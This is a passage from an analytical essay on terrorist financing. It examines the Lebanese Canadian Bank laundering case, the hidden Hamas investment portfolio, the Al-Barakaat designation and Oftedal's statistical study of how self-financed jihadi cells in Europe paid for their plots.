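The clearest warning came from the Lebanese Canadian Bank's own staff, who wrote a due diligence report, a check on a customer's background, about the Ellissa Exchange in 2006. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the staff reported that the exchange and its owners were implicated in smuggling cash out of Africa, including on flights from Ghana to Beirut. They also noted large cash deposits and transactions that did not fit the accounts, and that another Lebanese bank had already closed its accounts with the exchange.

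The bank's anti-money laundering committee told Ahmad Safa, a senior manager, to make the accounts comply with the rules, but they stayed open, still without proper checks. In about the same year, Safa made the Hassan Ayash Exchange the bank's main source of US dollars, so the bank came to depend on a customer it should have been scrutinizing.

Safa had also weakened an earlier safeguard. The bank required a signed slip stating the source of any cash transaction above $10,000, and it sent these slips to Lebanon's central bank. In 2003 he exempted certain customers, including the Yousser Company, which the Treasury later described as part of Hezbollah's unofficial treasury. Yousser could handle up to $60,000 a day in cash at one Beirut branch without a slip. If the prosecutors are right, the bank's managers overrode controls that worked.

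American banks saw less, but what they saw was still unusual. They handled the dollar wires and held the car buyers' accounts. One buyer, MGM Global Trading of South Windsor, Connecticut, received 352 wires worth $33.4 million in about four years, an average of roughly $95,000 each. Most of the American buyers had no office or car lot, and their only stock was cars on their way to a port.

The size of the payments was another clue. In its Federal Register findings (2013), FinCEN describes dozens of large, round-number wires from several exchange houses to one American car shipper, totaling more than $9 million between 2007 and 2010. One exchange house, Halawi, also split payments into smaller ones for no apparent reason. The prosecutors' list includes single wires of $49,880, $99,818 and $149,775, which look like round sums minus a fee.

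These signs were not enough, largely because the cars were real. Exporters shipped more than $1 billion worth of used cars from the United States to Benin between 2008 and 2010, far more than the suspect wires could have bought. Much of that trade was presumably honest. An honest exporter might also have few assets and receive large advance payments from Lebanese dealers. A bank in Connecticut could see a car business being paid for cars but not the cash arriving in Beirut.

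A comparison of the cash with American car sales exposed the scheme. According to the *New York Times*, US officials concluded that the American car lots were not selling nearly enough to account for the cash. Making that comparison required both sets of figures and a reason to put them together. Lebanon did not require travelers to declare cash, and Ghana's customs officers recorded cash declarations but had no particular reason to compare them with American car exports. Before October 2008, it was legal to carry declared cash through Ghana.

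A later audit gives a better idea of what a bank could have found. The Lebanese bank Société Générale de Banque au Liban (SGBL) agreed to buy the Lebanese Canadian Bank's assets in 2011, and auditors reviewed thousands of accounts before the sale. They scored accounts on warning signs such as repeated, very large cash deposits, split wires, and transfers between companies in unrelated lines of business. They found nearly 200 suspicious accounts, while American investigators had identified only a handful.

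This may not show that ordinary bank controls could have caught the network, because the auditors had the bank's complete ledgers and a strong reason to look, and they searched for customers with known links to Hezbollah. Deloitte's local affiliate had audited the bank for years beforehand, apparently without noticing the accounts that the Americans later picked out.

### Section 311 and the end of the bank

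Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank that it cannot prosecute or inspect. The Treasury must have "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the bank is a primary money laundering concern, and it must first consult the State Department and the Attorney General and weigh the bank's legitimate business. It does not need a conviction, and if the bank sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence in private.

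The Treasury can then choose among five "special measures". The first four require American banks to keep records or collect information, such as who really owns an account. The fifth lets the Treasury restrict or forbid correspondent accounts.

On February 10, 2011, FinCEN issued its finding against the Lebanese Canadian Bank and proposed the fifth measure. FinCEN said the bank's managers had been in frequent contact with members of the network and had personally processed their transactions. It did not name most of the individuals because its sources were sensitive. Some of the published arithmetic is careless. FinCEN put the bank's share of one set of transfers at $66.2 million out of $66.4 million and called this 94 percent, when it is more than 99 percent.

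The proposed rule never took effect, but American banks closed the Lebanese Canadian Bank's accounts anyway. Few banks would want to keep a customer the Treasury had just described this way. SGBL completed its purchase in September, and Lebanon's central bank revoked the old bank's license on September 20.

The decision to name Hezbollah was partly political. Officials in Washington argued about whether to mention the group, and some thought that blacklisting the bank without naming Hezbollah would disrupt the network and look less partisan. One official saw the case as "a great opportunity to dirty up Hezbollah", and his side won. The allegation could still be true, but the political motive is a good reason to examine the evidence behind it.

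### The lawsuit and the settlement

Prosecutors in New York filed their civil complaint in December 2011. It was largely a forfeiture action, in which the government sues for property it believes was involved in a crime and doesn't need a conviction first. The prosecutors also sought money laundering penalties from the companies.

The documented total for the car wires is about $330 million. Press reports often describe the case as a $483 million laundering scheme, but that figure is the sum of the penalties prosecutors sought, and it counts much of the money twice. Prosecutors claimed $229.9 million from the bank for wires it had sent, then claimed again from the Ayash and Ellissa exchanges for wires the exchanges had ordered, many of them through the same bank.

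The bank's remaining money was in Beirut, out of reach of an American court. As part of the sale to SGBL, $150 million had gone into an escrow account at another Lebanese bank, Banque Libano-Française. American law allows the government to seize an equivalent sum from a foreign bank's correspondent account in the United States, and in August 2012 it took $150 million from an account held by Banque Libano-Française, which was not accused of laundering the money. Maltz describes the transfer to that bank as an attempt to hide assets from the US government, but the DEA called it part of the purchase in its own announcement.

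The parties settled in June 2013. According to the DEA's *$102 Million Settlement Of Civil Forfeiture And Money Laundering Claims*, the Lebanese Canadian Bank forfeited $102 million of the seized money, and SGBL, which had claimed $90 million, received the remaining $48 million plus $12 million from the Lebanese Canadian Bank. The Ayash Exchange forfeited a little over $720,000 in a separate settlement. The case continued against other defendants.

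No criminal case against the bank followed. Politico reported in 2017, in an article reposted by Middle East Transparent, that the Justice Department had turned down investigators' requests to charge a Lebanese bank. The article blamed the Obama administration's wish for a nuclear deal with Iran. Levitt, the former Treasury official, criticized the article for a partisan slant, and it relies heavily on accounts from disappointed investigators.

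### What was proven and what was alleged

| Claim | Legal outcome |
|---|---|
| Harb trafficked drugs and laundered money | Conviction in a US court |
| The bank laundered drug money | Settlement, with $102 million forfeited |
| The Ayash Exchange took part | Settlement, with about $720,000 forfeited |
| Joumaa trafficked cocaine and laundered the proceeds | Indictment in Virginia in November 2011; whereabouts unknown that December |
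| The bank's managers knowingly helped | Allegation by FinCEN and prosecutors |
| Hezbollah received part of the money | Allegation, which Hezbollah denies |

Ali Fayyad, a Hezbollah strategist and member of the Lebanese parliament, told the *New York Times* that the drug allegations were propaganda and that his organization had "no relationship to the Lebanese Canadian Bank". His denial of a relationship is hard to accept. According to the prosecutors, a bank committee discussed in October 2006 the Treasury's designation of the Yousser Company and its director, and the bank then kept both as customers. Lebanese law did not treat Hezbollah as a terrorist group, so a Lebanese bank could legally hold such accounts.

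The prosecutors alleged that Joumaa's organization paid Hezbollah security men to guard cash arriving at Beirut airport. They described couriers whom airport staff called off the plane first and escorted to private rooms. The DEA also believed that Hezbollah took a share of Joumaa's drug money, either from the exchange houses or through the bank, which suggests that the DEA was not sure how the payments worked. Officials refused to disclose their evidence.

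Much of the published evidence concerns personal contacts. Israeli intercepts indicated that Joumaa was in touch with a member of a Hezbollah unit, and phones seized at the Paris hotel had connections to Hezbollah strongholds in southern Lebanon. Joumaa was Sunni and Hezbollah is Shiite, so religious loyalty is an unlikely motive, though he might have paid for protection. The airport allegation is the most specific and involves a fee for a service. It is plausible because Hezbollah controlled the airport, but no one has published a record of such a payment.

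### Where the money went next

The network kept operating after the bank collapsed, and the DEA reported in April 2013 that it had turned to two other Lebanese exchange houses, Rmeiti and Halawi. Rmeiti and its owner had already paid at least $25 million to American car dealers and exporters connected with Joumaa's network between 2008 and March 2011, and Halawi had sent many of its wire transfers for cars through the Lebanese Canadian Bank. The exposure therefore seems to have shifted work to existing partners more than it forced the network to build a new structure.

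Halawi's customers still flew cash from Benin to Beirut and deposited it at an office that asked for no proof of where it came from. But Halawi now avoided Lebanese banks and sent the wires through countries such as China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where it expected less American scrutiny. In early 2012 its managers or staff helped arrange more than $4 million in wires for the car network. About six months after the New York complaint, its owner helped set up a new car lot in Benin, and by mid-2012 the network planned to move $224 million in vehicle shipping contracts through that lot.

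In April 2013 FinCEN found both exchange houses to be primary money laundering concerns, the first time the Treasury had used Section 311 against a foreign financial institution that was not a bank. FinCEN ordered American banks to report any transactions with them for 120 days and proposed to bar both from correspondent accounts. It also alleged that Hezbollah had replaced Ali Kharroubi, the owner of the Ellissa Exchange, with a member of the Rmeiti business as a key handler of its transfers by December 2011, within a year of Kharroubi's designation.

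Treasury officials acknowledged that most of the nearly 200 suspect accounts had moved to other Lebanese banks. The central bank's governor privately attributed much of the activity to the way people do business in Africa. He said he had referred the remaining problem accounts to the public prosecutor, but the prosecutor's deputy for money laundering said he had received nothing.

FinCEN withdrew its proposed rule against the Lebanese Canadian Bank in September 2015 because the bank no longer existed. FinCEN stated in its notice, *Withdrawal of the Proposed Rulemaking against Lebanese Canadian Bank SAL*, that it was not acknowledging any remedial measure by the bank. The investigation still produced new leads, and the DEA credits it with starting a European case, made public in 2016, against Hezbollah-linked couriers.

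The car trade kept growing. Maltz cites a December 2016 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found many of the dealers named in the case were still shipping cars to West Africa, and that vehicle exports to Benin had risen from $47 million in 2005 to $434 million in 2015. The newspaper concluded that the laundering scheme was still running, but the export figures alone don't prove that because they include legitimate sales.

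## Large funds that went unseen, were left alone or were wrongly blamed

The Holy Land Foundation and the Lebanese Canadian Bank are well documented because American prosecutors took both to court. When officials find a structure but leave it alone, or accuse it but can't bring charges, there is usually no trial record. A few such cases have come to light through newspapers and official inquiries, and they weaken the claim that large structures get caught.

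### The Hamas investment portfolio

For more than a decade, Hamas secretly owned businesses abroad. *Treasury Targets Covert Hamas Investment Network and Finance Official*, the U.S. Treasury's May 2022 sanctions notice, valued the assets at more than $500 million and identified companies in Sudan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and the United Arab Emirates. An Investment Office managed them under the Shura Council, the group's governing body. Iran paid for most of Hamas's military wing, and the portfolio gave Hamas an income of its own.

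The businesses were real and included mining, chicken farming and road building companies in Sudan, twin skyscrapers in the Emirates and a property developer in Algeria, according to a December 2023 *New York Times* investigation reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). One company run by Hisham Qafisheh, the Investment Office's deputy head, won a $500 million highway contract in Sudan.

The public records did not name Hamas as an owner. In 2018 Saudi Arabia arrested the portfolio's bookkeeper, Mahmoud Ghazal, and two men who held positions in 18 of the companies. The two men told their interrogators that they were shareholders in name only and that Qafisheh owned their stakes. Saudi interrogation methods are harsh, so these confessions would be weak evidence on their own, but they fit ledgers that Israel had obtained separately. Other holdings had more layers of ownership. Abdelbasit Hamza,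 a Sudanese manager of the portfolio, used a company in Sudan to hold his stake in a company that mines gold in Egypt, according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists.

The most exposed company was Trend GYO, a Turkish property developer. Hamas elements held about 75 percent of its issued capital in 2018, yet its shares traded on the Istanbul stock exchange. In 2019 American and European banks held more than 3 percent of the publicly traded shares for clients, and the investment arm of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints bought more than 200,000 shares through an adviser. Nothing indicates that any of them knew of a link to Hamas. A bank checking Trend's payments would have seen ordinary payments to a property developer, because Hamas hid its ownership of the company.

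Israeli investigators from a unit called Task Force Harpoon were tracking Hamas's portfolio of companies by 2015. The Treasury dates the merger of several Hamas companies in Sudan to 2010, so the portfolio had probably gone unseen for some years. The investigators kept finding the same Hamas-linked people as shareholders, executives and directors of companies that looked unrelated. The first lead isn't public. Udi Levy, who ran the unit, recalls only that a Mossad officer on his team showed him the portfolio.

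Levy says he told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about it in 2015 and that Netanyahu "didn't care that much". In 2016 a new Mossad chief dissolved the unit, though a smaller group kept working on the case. In 2018 that group obtained Ghazal's ledgers from the computer of a senior Hamas official, by means that are unclear. The ledgers covered 2012 to 2018, listed the companies' values and recorded, in code, large sums for Gaza and the West Bank. Israel gave the ledgers to American officials in early 2019. The Treasury imposed sanctions in May 2022, and every company it listed had appeared in the ledgers.

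Both governments were concentrating on sanctions against Iran. Israeli leaders also believed that Hamas preferred governing to fighting, and Netanyahu was encouraging Qatar to send money to Gaza. He denies that he stopped paying attention to Hamas. Treasury officials deny that they delayed and say that sanctions are complicated to issue. By June 2021, former Harpoon members were frustrated enough to post some of the records on Facebook, hoping journalists and investors would notice.

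### What the delay cost

The largest known transfer came before Israel had the ledgers. Israeli investigators were already watching the portfolio and had estimated that Hamas took $10 million to $15 million a year from the companies' profits. After the 2016 reorganization, they learned that it had also sold assets for more than $75 million, several years' worth of the profits they had estimated. An Israeli intelligence assessment concluded that the money went to Gaza and helped rebuild Hamas's military infrastructure.

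Hamas probably received less in the three years before the sanctions than the $30 million to $45 million implied by the annual estimate, because it lost much of its Sudanese income after Omar al-Bashir's government fell in April 2019. By September 2021 the new authorities had taken over at least a dozen companies that officials linked to Hamas, according to *Sudan Closes Door on Support for Hamas*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

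Turkish company records show smaller sums. Qafisheh sold more than $500,000 of Trend stock in 2019, and another investor, Hamid Al Ahmar, sold $1.6 million in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, Trend paid more than $7.5 million to a construction company that Qafisheh owned with two other shareholders. Some of that money may have paid for construction work, and no public record traces any of it to Hamas.

Earlier sanctions might not have stopped these payments, and would probably have done more to keep Western investors out than to cut off the owners. Turkey does not enforce American sanctions on Hamas, and Trend's share price more than doubled in the year and a half after the U.S. Treasury sanctioned it. Two sanctioned shareholders sold $4.3 million of stock in that time. In October 2023, the Treasury accused Musa Dudin, an Investment Office official, of transferring ownership of Trend to others to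 disguise its connection to Hamas.

Levy and Tamir Pardo, the head of the Mossad until 2016, believe that stopping the money could have prevented or weakened the attacks of October 7, 2023. Both men have a reason to defend the unit that their successors closed. The *Times* found that the money's importance to the attacks was unknown.

### Al-Barakaat

Al-Barakaat was a money-transfer company that served Somalis abroad. Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale founded it in 1985, and by September 2001 it had more than 180 offices in 40 countries. Somalia had no banking system, so emigrants used the company to support their families, and the United Nations used it to pay for relief work. Among the large cases, it is the clearest example of financial reporting leading to an investigation, because bank reports drew American investigators to it. But the investigators never proved that it had financed terrorism.

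The 9/11 Commission's *Al-Barakaat Case Study*, a chapter of the 2004 staff study, explains how the company worked. A customer in Minneapolis handed cash to a local office, which sent a message to an office in Somalia, and that office paid the recipient. The offices later settled with each other by sending larger sums through Jumale's accounts at a bank in Dubai. Abdullahi Farah, who owned one of the Minneapolis offices, sent about $200,000 a month this way and earned about $1,200 from it.

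This bulk settlement made many family remittances look like one suspicious business. In the summer of 1996 a Minneapolis bank began filing suspicious activity reports because the customer was making large deposits and wiring the money the next day to a single account in the Emirates. There were hundreds of these reports by September 2001. The FBI opened a money laundering case in May 1997 and closed it in August 1998, because agents could not find a crime behind the money or learn what the transfers were for.

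Intelligence files contained more alarming claims. Informants said that Osama bin Laden had given Jumale $1 million to start the company and that it sent part of its profits to Al-Itihaad Al-Islamiya, a Somali Islamist group. Two sources who claimed direct contact with senior management supported parts of this, and an FBI agent in Minneapolis believed them. But most of the other sources were repeating hearsay, and an American embassy warned that its sources might be spreading rumors about business rivals. The agent needed 13 months to get permission to brief the local prosecutor.

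After September 11, the White House wanted a major designation every four weeks, and Treasury officials gave this one preliminary approval based on a one-page memo. Investigators asked for another 60 to 90 days but did not get them. The analysts who prepared the case received only about half of the relevant intelligence, and some of the best reports were missing. To list a branch office, they only had to show that it belonged to the network, and a telephone list or business directory was enough evidence.

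On November 7, 2001, federal agents raided eight offices in the United States. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill estimated that $25 million a year went from the company to terrorist operations. Investigators later found that the company's total profits were about $700,000 a year, so his estimate was about 36 times its entire profit.

An American team then went to the Emirates, where the authorities gave it full access. It interviewed 23 people, including Jumale, and reviewed about two million pages of records. It found no direct evidence of a link to terrorism, but some transactions remained unexplained. Two organizations had made unusually large deposits into a Kuwaiti charity official's account that Jumale could control, and the money was then withdrawn in cash. Jumale said the money was for charitable and religious projects in Somalia, such as building a mosque. The agents doubted him but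 had no way to check.

Analysts at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) rejected the FBI's conclusion, arguing that the FBI had ignored intelligence, that many documents still awaited translation, and that the company had at least laundered money. Their case looks weaker given a footnote in the staff study, which reports that intelligence officials had dropped the sources for much of the reporting on al-Qaeda because they suspected fabrication. Prosecutors charged only one person in the case, a customer, with minor welfare fraud.

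The United Nations estimated that the closure halved remittances to Somalia. The government froze about $298,000 that Farah was holding for his customers, many of whom did not believe his explanation. Garad Nor, another Minneapolis remitter and an American citizen, could not legally buy anything for five months. The staff found no evidence that the closure hurt al-Qaeda financially.

The government reversed itself slowly. OFAC removed the Minneapolis and Columbus remitters and two Swedish citizens from its list in August 2002, after Farah and Nor had sued. OFAC's *Unblocking of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons* (2009) removed two Barakaat entities based in Sweden. The UN took Jumale and 17 companies off its al-Qaeda list in February 2012, according to its *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes One Individual and 17 Entities* (2012). According to a Federal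 Register notice, the United States removed another 27 entities and two people in February 2020, more than eighteen years after listing them.

Jumale remained under the UN's separate sanctions for Somalia after it took him off the al-Qaeda list. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Somalia and Eritrea Amends One Entry* (2012) described him as one of the chief financiers of al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, and accused a telecommunications company created by former Al-Barakaat leaders of paying it hundreds of thousands of dollars. The UN removed him from the Somalia list too in March 2014, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2015). The accusations that give dates concern his conduct from 2007 onward, so even if they are true, they don't strengthen the evidence from 2001. Al-Barakaat may not have been innocent, but the American government could not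 support its accusation.

### Charities that stayed open under suspicion

The al-Haramain Islamic Foundation was one of Saudi Arabia's most prominent charities. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Al Haramain Case Study*, from the mid- to late 1990s the US government found signs that some of the charity's staff and branches might be helping al-Qaeda and similar groups. The government took no action against the charity before September 11, and it did not press the Saudi government to act, because terrorist financing was not a priority in relations between the two countries.

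These suspicions concerned only some staff and offices, so this was weaker exposure than the FBI's knowledge of the Holy Land Foundation. When a large charity does real relief work while a few branches divert money, investigators have to decide how much of the charity to close.

The FBI had a similar record with two Illinois charities, Global Relief and Benevolence. The 9/11 Commission's *The Illinois Charities Case Study* reports that agents had investigated both for several years before the government shut them down after September 11. Global Relief worked in 25 countries at the time, and its size may have attracted attention but did not prompt officials to act.

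### Exposure and interruption

*Interruption* is the point at which a structure can no longer move its money. Neither exposure nor designation guarantees it. The table compares when authorities knew or suspected something with when the American government first acted publicly.

| Structure | Knowledge or suspicion | First public US action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Land Foundation | FBI, by spring 1994 | December 2001 | More than 7 years |
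| Hamas portfolio | Israel, by 2015; United States, early 2019 | May 2022 | About 7 years after Israel knew, 3 after the US did |
| Al-Haramain | US suspicion of some staff and branches, mid- to late 1990s | After September 2001 | Several years |
| Lebanese Canadian Bank | DEA, probably after mid-2007 | February 2011 | Probably under 4 years |
| Al-Barakaat | FBI case opened May 1997 | November 2001 | 4½ years, with no proof of terrorist financing |

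The American government acted against three of these five structures only after September 11. The Treasury imposed its second round of sanctions on the Hamas portfolio on October 18, 2023, eleven days after the Hamas attack. These dates reflect when terrorist financing became urgent to officials, and are weak evidence of how hard the structures were to find.

Agents may delay closing a financing network because they are learning from it. The Office of Naval Intelligence was in the middle of a major operation on Al-Barakaat when the Treasury closed the network. With more time, the government might also have avoided making an accusation it couldn't prove. But the Israeli and American officials who held the Hamas ledgers don't claim they were waiting for more intelligence.

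Some structures can't go in the table because no one has disclosed when the authorities learned of them. On October 2, 2026, the Treasury sanctioned two people in France and a member of Hamas's military wing in Gaza. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Hamas Financiers Over $2 Million Sham Charity Scheme* (2026) reports that they were accused of collecting more than $2 million through sham charities since 2020, including $1.5 million after October 7, 2023. The man in Gaza advertised the fundraising accounts on his social media, so investigators may have known for years or may have missed public evidence.

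Designation interrupted the Holy Land Foundation's financing because its offices and accounts were in the United States. The Lebanese Canadian Bank closed, but its laundering customers moved to other exchange houses. Efforts to interrupt financing in Turkey have largely failed. In July 2026 the Treasury sanctioned a Turkish money exchange that it accused of transferring hundreds of thousands of dollars for Hamas, after earlier rounds of sanctions in January and March. Long War Journal's *US Treasury sanctions Turkish Hamas financiers as Erdogan presses for F-35s* (2026) concludes that Turkey still provides Hamas with fundraising channels. The journal is published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, and the article argues against selling Turkey fighter jets, but the repeated sanctions support its conclusion about fundraising.

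### Why nobody can count the ones that got away

After a cell carries out an attack, police can usually identify the attackers, reconstruct their finances and determine whether anyone had noticed them. Comparing these cells with those that police stopped before an attack gives a rough idea of how often the authorities miss one, though it leaves out cells that gave up quietly.

A financing organization can stay hidden because an attack it helped pay for may not lead investigators back to it. For example, nothing that happened in Gaza would have led investigators to a chicken farm in Sudan.

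The share of organizations that authorities catch is the number they have found divided by the total, including those still hidden. If they have found 40 and 10 remain hidden, they have caught 80 percent. If 360 remain hidden, they have caught 10 percent. The 40 known cases would look the same either way, so they cannot show what share authorities have caught.

Even the number of large funds found is unreliable, because it can include organizations that were wrongly blamed. In November 2001, for example, shutting down Al-Barakaat would have counted as a major success. Figures for how long organizations last cover only those that authorities discovered. The average is probably too short, because organizations that are still hidden may have lasted longest.

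Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two samples, and the same method could in principle estimate how many terrorist financing organizations exist, including undetected ones. If one agency had found 20 organizations, another had found 30, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 30 ÷ 10, or 60. The method requires the agencies to search independently, but in practice they share leads. Saudi Arabia, for example, passed its files on the Hamas portfolio to Washington expecting them to reach Israel. Shared leads increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

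When a government falls, its successors may open files and seize companies that foreign investigators had never heard of, which can provide a more independent sample. Sudan seized companies after 2019. Comparing them with the companies in the Israeli ledgers would show how many Israel had missed, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has done this.

The known cases also overrepresent organizations that had to attract attention. The Holy Land Foundation and the French charities advertised because they needed donors. The Hamas companies got their money from rents, contracts and share sales and had no reason to tell anyone who owned them. Any large organizations that remain hidden are therefore more likely to resemble the Hamas companies than a public charity.

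## How self-financed cells pay for attacks and how often they carry them out

Researchers can compare cells that attacked with cells that didn't, because an attack reveals the cell behind it. The most useful comparison is in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It found that 53 percent of the cells that paid for everything themselves carried out their plot, compared with 21 percent of cells with outside support. This fits the idea that small, unconnected cells are hard to detect, but the comparison is based on only 14 attacks.

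### Forty cells in Western Europe

Oftedal started from Petter Nesser's chronologies, which list 123 jihadi plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nesser had graded the plots by whether they had a known jihadi perpetrator, an identified target and solid evidence, such as bomb materials or a suicide note. Forty cells were behind the 49 plots that received the top grade. Oftedal searched court documents and press reports for each cell's income, transfers and spending.

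Oftedal counts pay, bank loans, credit card debt, help from relatives and the proceeds of crime as a self-financed cell's own money. Donations, charity money and payments from other terrorists count as outside support.

Sorting the cells this way involves some guesswork. A cell whose backers were never discovered is counted as self-financed. Oftedal also assumed, without direct evidence, that terrorist organizations had paid a few attackers whom they had trained or equipped, including Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001. Dhiren Barot, who plotted attacks in Britain and the United States, reportedly asked al-Qaeda for money but had received none when police arrested him in 2004. Oftedal lists only salaries as income for his cell, so it counts as self-financed despite his connections.

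### What the plots cost and who paid

| Estimated cost | Cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent before the plot was stopped | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Thirty of the 40 cells spent less than $10,000. The estimates include travel, training, weapons, vehicles and rent for places to make bombs, but not ordinary living costs. When police stopped a plot, Oftedal counted only what the cell had already spent. Barot had budgeted £70,000 (about $128,000) for one of his plots, but the table lists him under $1,000 to $10,000. Early arrests therefore partly explain why so many cells fall below $10,000.

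The most common source of money was ordinary income, with members of 58 percent of the cells using their own pay, state benefits or savings. Theft and robbery contributed in 28 percent, as did illegal trade in goods such as drugs, cars and forged documents. A quarter of the cells had support from an international terrorist organization. Oftedal gave every source equal weight, so these figures measure how common each one was, not how much money it brought in.

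Charities, which received much attention after 2001, appear in two cases, or 5 percent. One of the men in the 2006 plot to bomb airliners with liquid explosives had worked for a charity, and press reports accused him of diverting its money to the other plotters. The British charity regulator could neither prove nor disprove this. In 2011 members of a Birmingham cell collected more than £13,000 on the street in a charity's name, kept most of it, and then lost £9,000 trading currencies.

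Cheap plots could still be hard to pay for. Oftedal found explicit references to a lack of money in almost a third of the cases. Saajid Badat, who was meant to bomb a second airliner in 2001, claimed he agreed to carry his bomb to Britain only because al-Qaeda bought him a ticket he couldn't afford.

Self-financing became more common over time. None of the cells before 2002 was entirely self-financed, compared with 8 of 18 (44 percent) from 2002 to 2007 and 11 of 18 (61 percent) from 2008 to 2013. The counts come from Oftedal's list of cells, which includes only four for the first period, although she counts five in her text. With so few cells, the rise from 8 to 11 could easily be chance. The clearest change is from no entirely self-financed cells before 2002 to about half afterwards.

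Oftedal suggests that stricter financial controls after September 11 made it harder for al-Qaeda to send money to cells in Europe, though she notes that her data show only a correlation. If she is right, the controls cut off outside support but also pushed the remaining cells towards funding that banks find harder to recognize. Jihadi networks were also becoming less centralized, which would have produced the same shift even without the controls.

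### The London bombings of July 2005

On July 7, 2005, four men killed 52 people with bombs on three Underground trains and a bus. The House of Commons' *Report of the official account of the bombings in London* (2006) put the cost of the attacks at under £8,000, mainly for trips abroad, bomb-making equipment, rent, car hire and travel within Britain. It found no evidence of outside income, although the police were still investigating.

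Mohammad Sidique Khan appears to have provided most of the money. He had worked full-time for three years after university and had a reasonable credit rating, several bank accounts with small balances, credit cards and a £10,000 personal loan, which alone could have paid for the whole operation. His finances were active in October 2004 and again from March 2005. He defaulted on the loan and overdrew his accounts.

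In the weeks before the attack, another of the bombers, Jermaine Lindsay, made purchases with checks that bounced. He also bought perfume and traded it on the internet for material useful in making the bombs. Bank investigators visited his house about the bad debt on July 8, the day after he died. If they had come a week earlier, they would probably have seen him only as a debtor and left with a promise to pay.

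The physical traces were stranger than the financial ones. Fumes from the mixtures the group made in a rented flat in a student area of Leeds killed the tops of the plants outside the windows. The families of two of the men noticed that the men's hair had become lighter, which the men blamed on chlorine from swimming pools. On May 27 police investigated an aggravated burglary involving Lindsay's car, but they could not trace the car or the people in it.

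Oftedal mentions newspaper reports that another bomber, Shehzad Tanweer, left £121,000 of unknown origin in a bank account, which may be a complication. Police reportedly became convinced that the money had not come from a terrorist organization and thought it might be a relative's attempt at tax fraud. The group also doesn't seem to have had the money available, since it spent less than £8,000 and ran up debts to do so.

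Financial records were more useful after the attack, when investigators had names to search for. The US Treasury says its program for searching records of international bank transfers helped in the London bombings case.

### The Doctor Cell

On June 29, 2007, two men left car bombs in London, one outside a nightclub, but neither exploded. The next day they drove a car into the terminal at Glasgow Airport, where it caught fire. One of the men, an Indian engineer named Kafeel Ahmed, died of his injuries. The other, Bilal Abdulla, an Iraqi junior doctor at a hospital in Paisley, near Glasgow, received a prison sentence of at least 32 years. A jury acquitted a third man, a Jordanian junior doctor whom Oftedal calls Mohammed A. He admitted giving Abdulla money but said he hadn't known what it was for.

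Court papers record the group's finances in unusual detail. Oftedal estimates that the group had about £12,000 from April to June, mostly from Abdulla's salary and savings. At the end of March, Abdulla told Ahmed in an online chat that he would have £3,000 left after paying April's rent, and that they could ask Mohammed A. for more.

Mohammed A. was short of money himself. He had forgotten to renew his medical registration, so his hospital could not pay him for part of the spring, and in June he received £117 instead of his usual £2,400. He asked a friend to repay a £1,000 loan, and the friend withdrew the money from cash machines over four days. Mohammed A. added £300 of his own and gave Abdulla £1,300 in cash on May 26.

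The largest expense was five used cars, which Abdulla and Ahmed bought from five sellers between June 2 and June 16 for £3,450 in total. The house where they built the bombs cost about £2,000 to rent. They spent the rest on a flight from India, car hire, travel, and materials bought in more than 20 shop visits in several cities. Oftedal puts the total at £7,000 to £8,000, about what the London bombings cost.

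Abdulla's bank could see a doctor's salary, rent and some cash withdrawals. The oddest thing the men did was buy five old cars in fifteen days, but they paid mostly in cash and each seller saw only one sale, so nobody outside the group could tell that they had bought five. Oftedal concludes that it was nearly impossible to recognize that the fundraising was connected with terrorism. She adds that the members were unusually well educated and that less educated people would find it harder to get steady jobs and take the same precautions.

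Self-financed attackers don't share a habit that a bank could look for. Roshonara Choudhry, a British woman who stabbed a member of parliament in 2010, paid off her student loan on the day of the attack and emptied her bank accounts. Her friends said she feared that her family would be liable for the debt. Oftedal suggests that when investigators already suspect someone, sudden repayments or withdrawals may mean an attack is close. Khan, however, left his debts unpaid. A bank that treated both behaviors as warnings would flag everyone who pays off a loan or defaults on one.

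### Ten of nineteen against four of nineteen

Oftedal had enough information to classify 38 of the 40 cells. The counts in the table follow from her percentages.

| Financing | Cells | Carried out their plot | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely self-financed | 19 | 10 (53 percent) | 9 |
| Some or all support from outside | 19 | 4 (21 percent) | 15 |

A Fisher exact test measures how easily chance could produce a gap like this. If financing made no difference, the 14 attacks would fall at random among the 38 cells. Of the roughly 9.67 billion ways to pick 14 cells out of 38, about 440 million give the self-financed group ten or more, a chance of 4.6 percent. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided probability, or p-value, is about 0.09, above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance. The result is suggestive, but there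 are several reasons to be more cautious than the p-value implies.

Oftedal reports that self-financed plots were generally cheaper and less complicated than plots with outside support, and that smaller cells without foreign fighters conducted them. One man with an axe has fewer chances to make a mistake than a group building bombs, however the plot is financed. Her list includes seven self-financed plots that cost under $1,000 (her text counts six), and at least five of them ended in attacks, including the stabbing by Choudhry and the murder of a soldier in Woolwich, London, in 2013. Without those seven, at most 5 of the remaining 12 self-financed cells carried out their plot, which is still a higher rate than 4 of 19, but the p-value rises to about 0.25.

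The way Nesser graded the plots may also inflate the success rate of the cheapest ones. If police stop a man who was planning a kitchen-knife attack, they may find little solid evidence of a plot, so the case would get a lower grade and drop out of the sample. If he attacks someone, the evidence is clear and the case stays in the sample.

It also isn't obvious what counts as carrying out a plot. Oftedal doesn't name the cells she counted, but the four with outside support are easy to work out:

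- the network behind the bombings in France in 1995
- the Madrid train bombers of 2004
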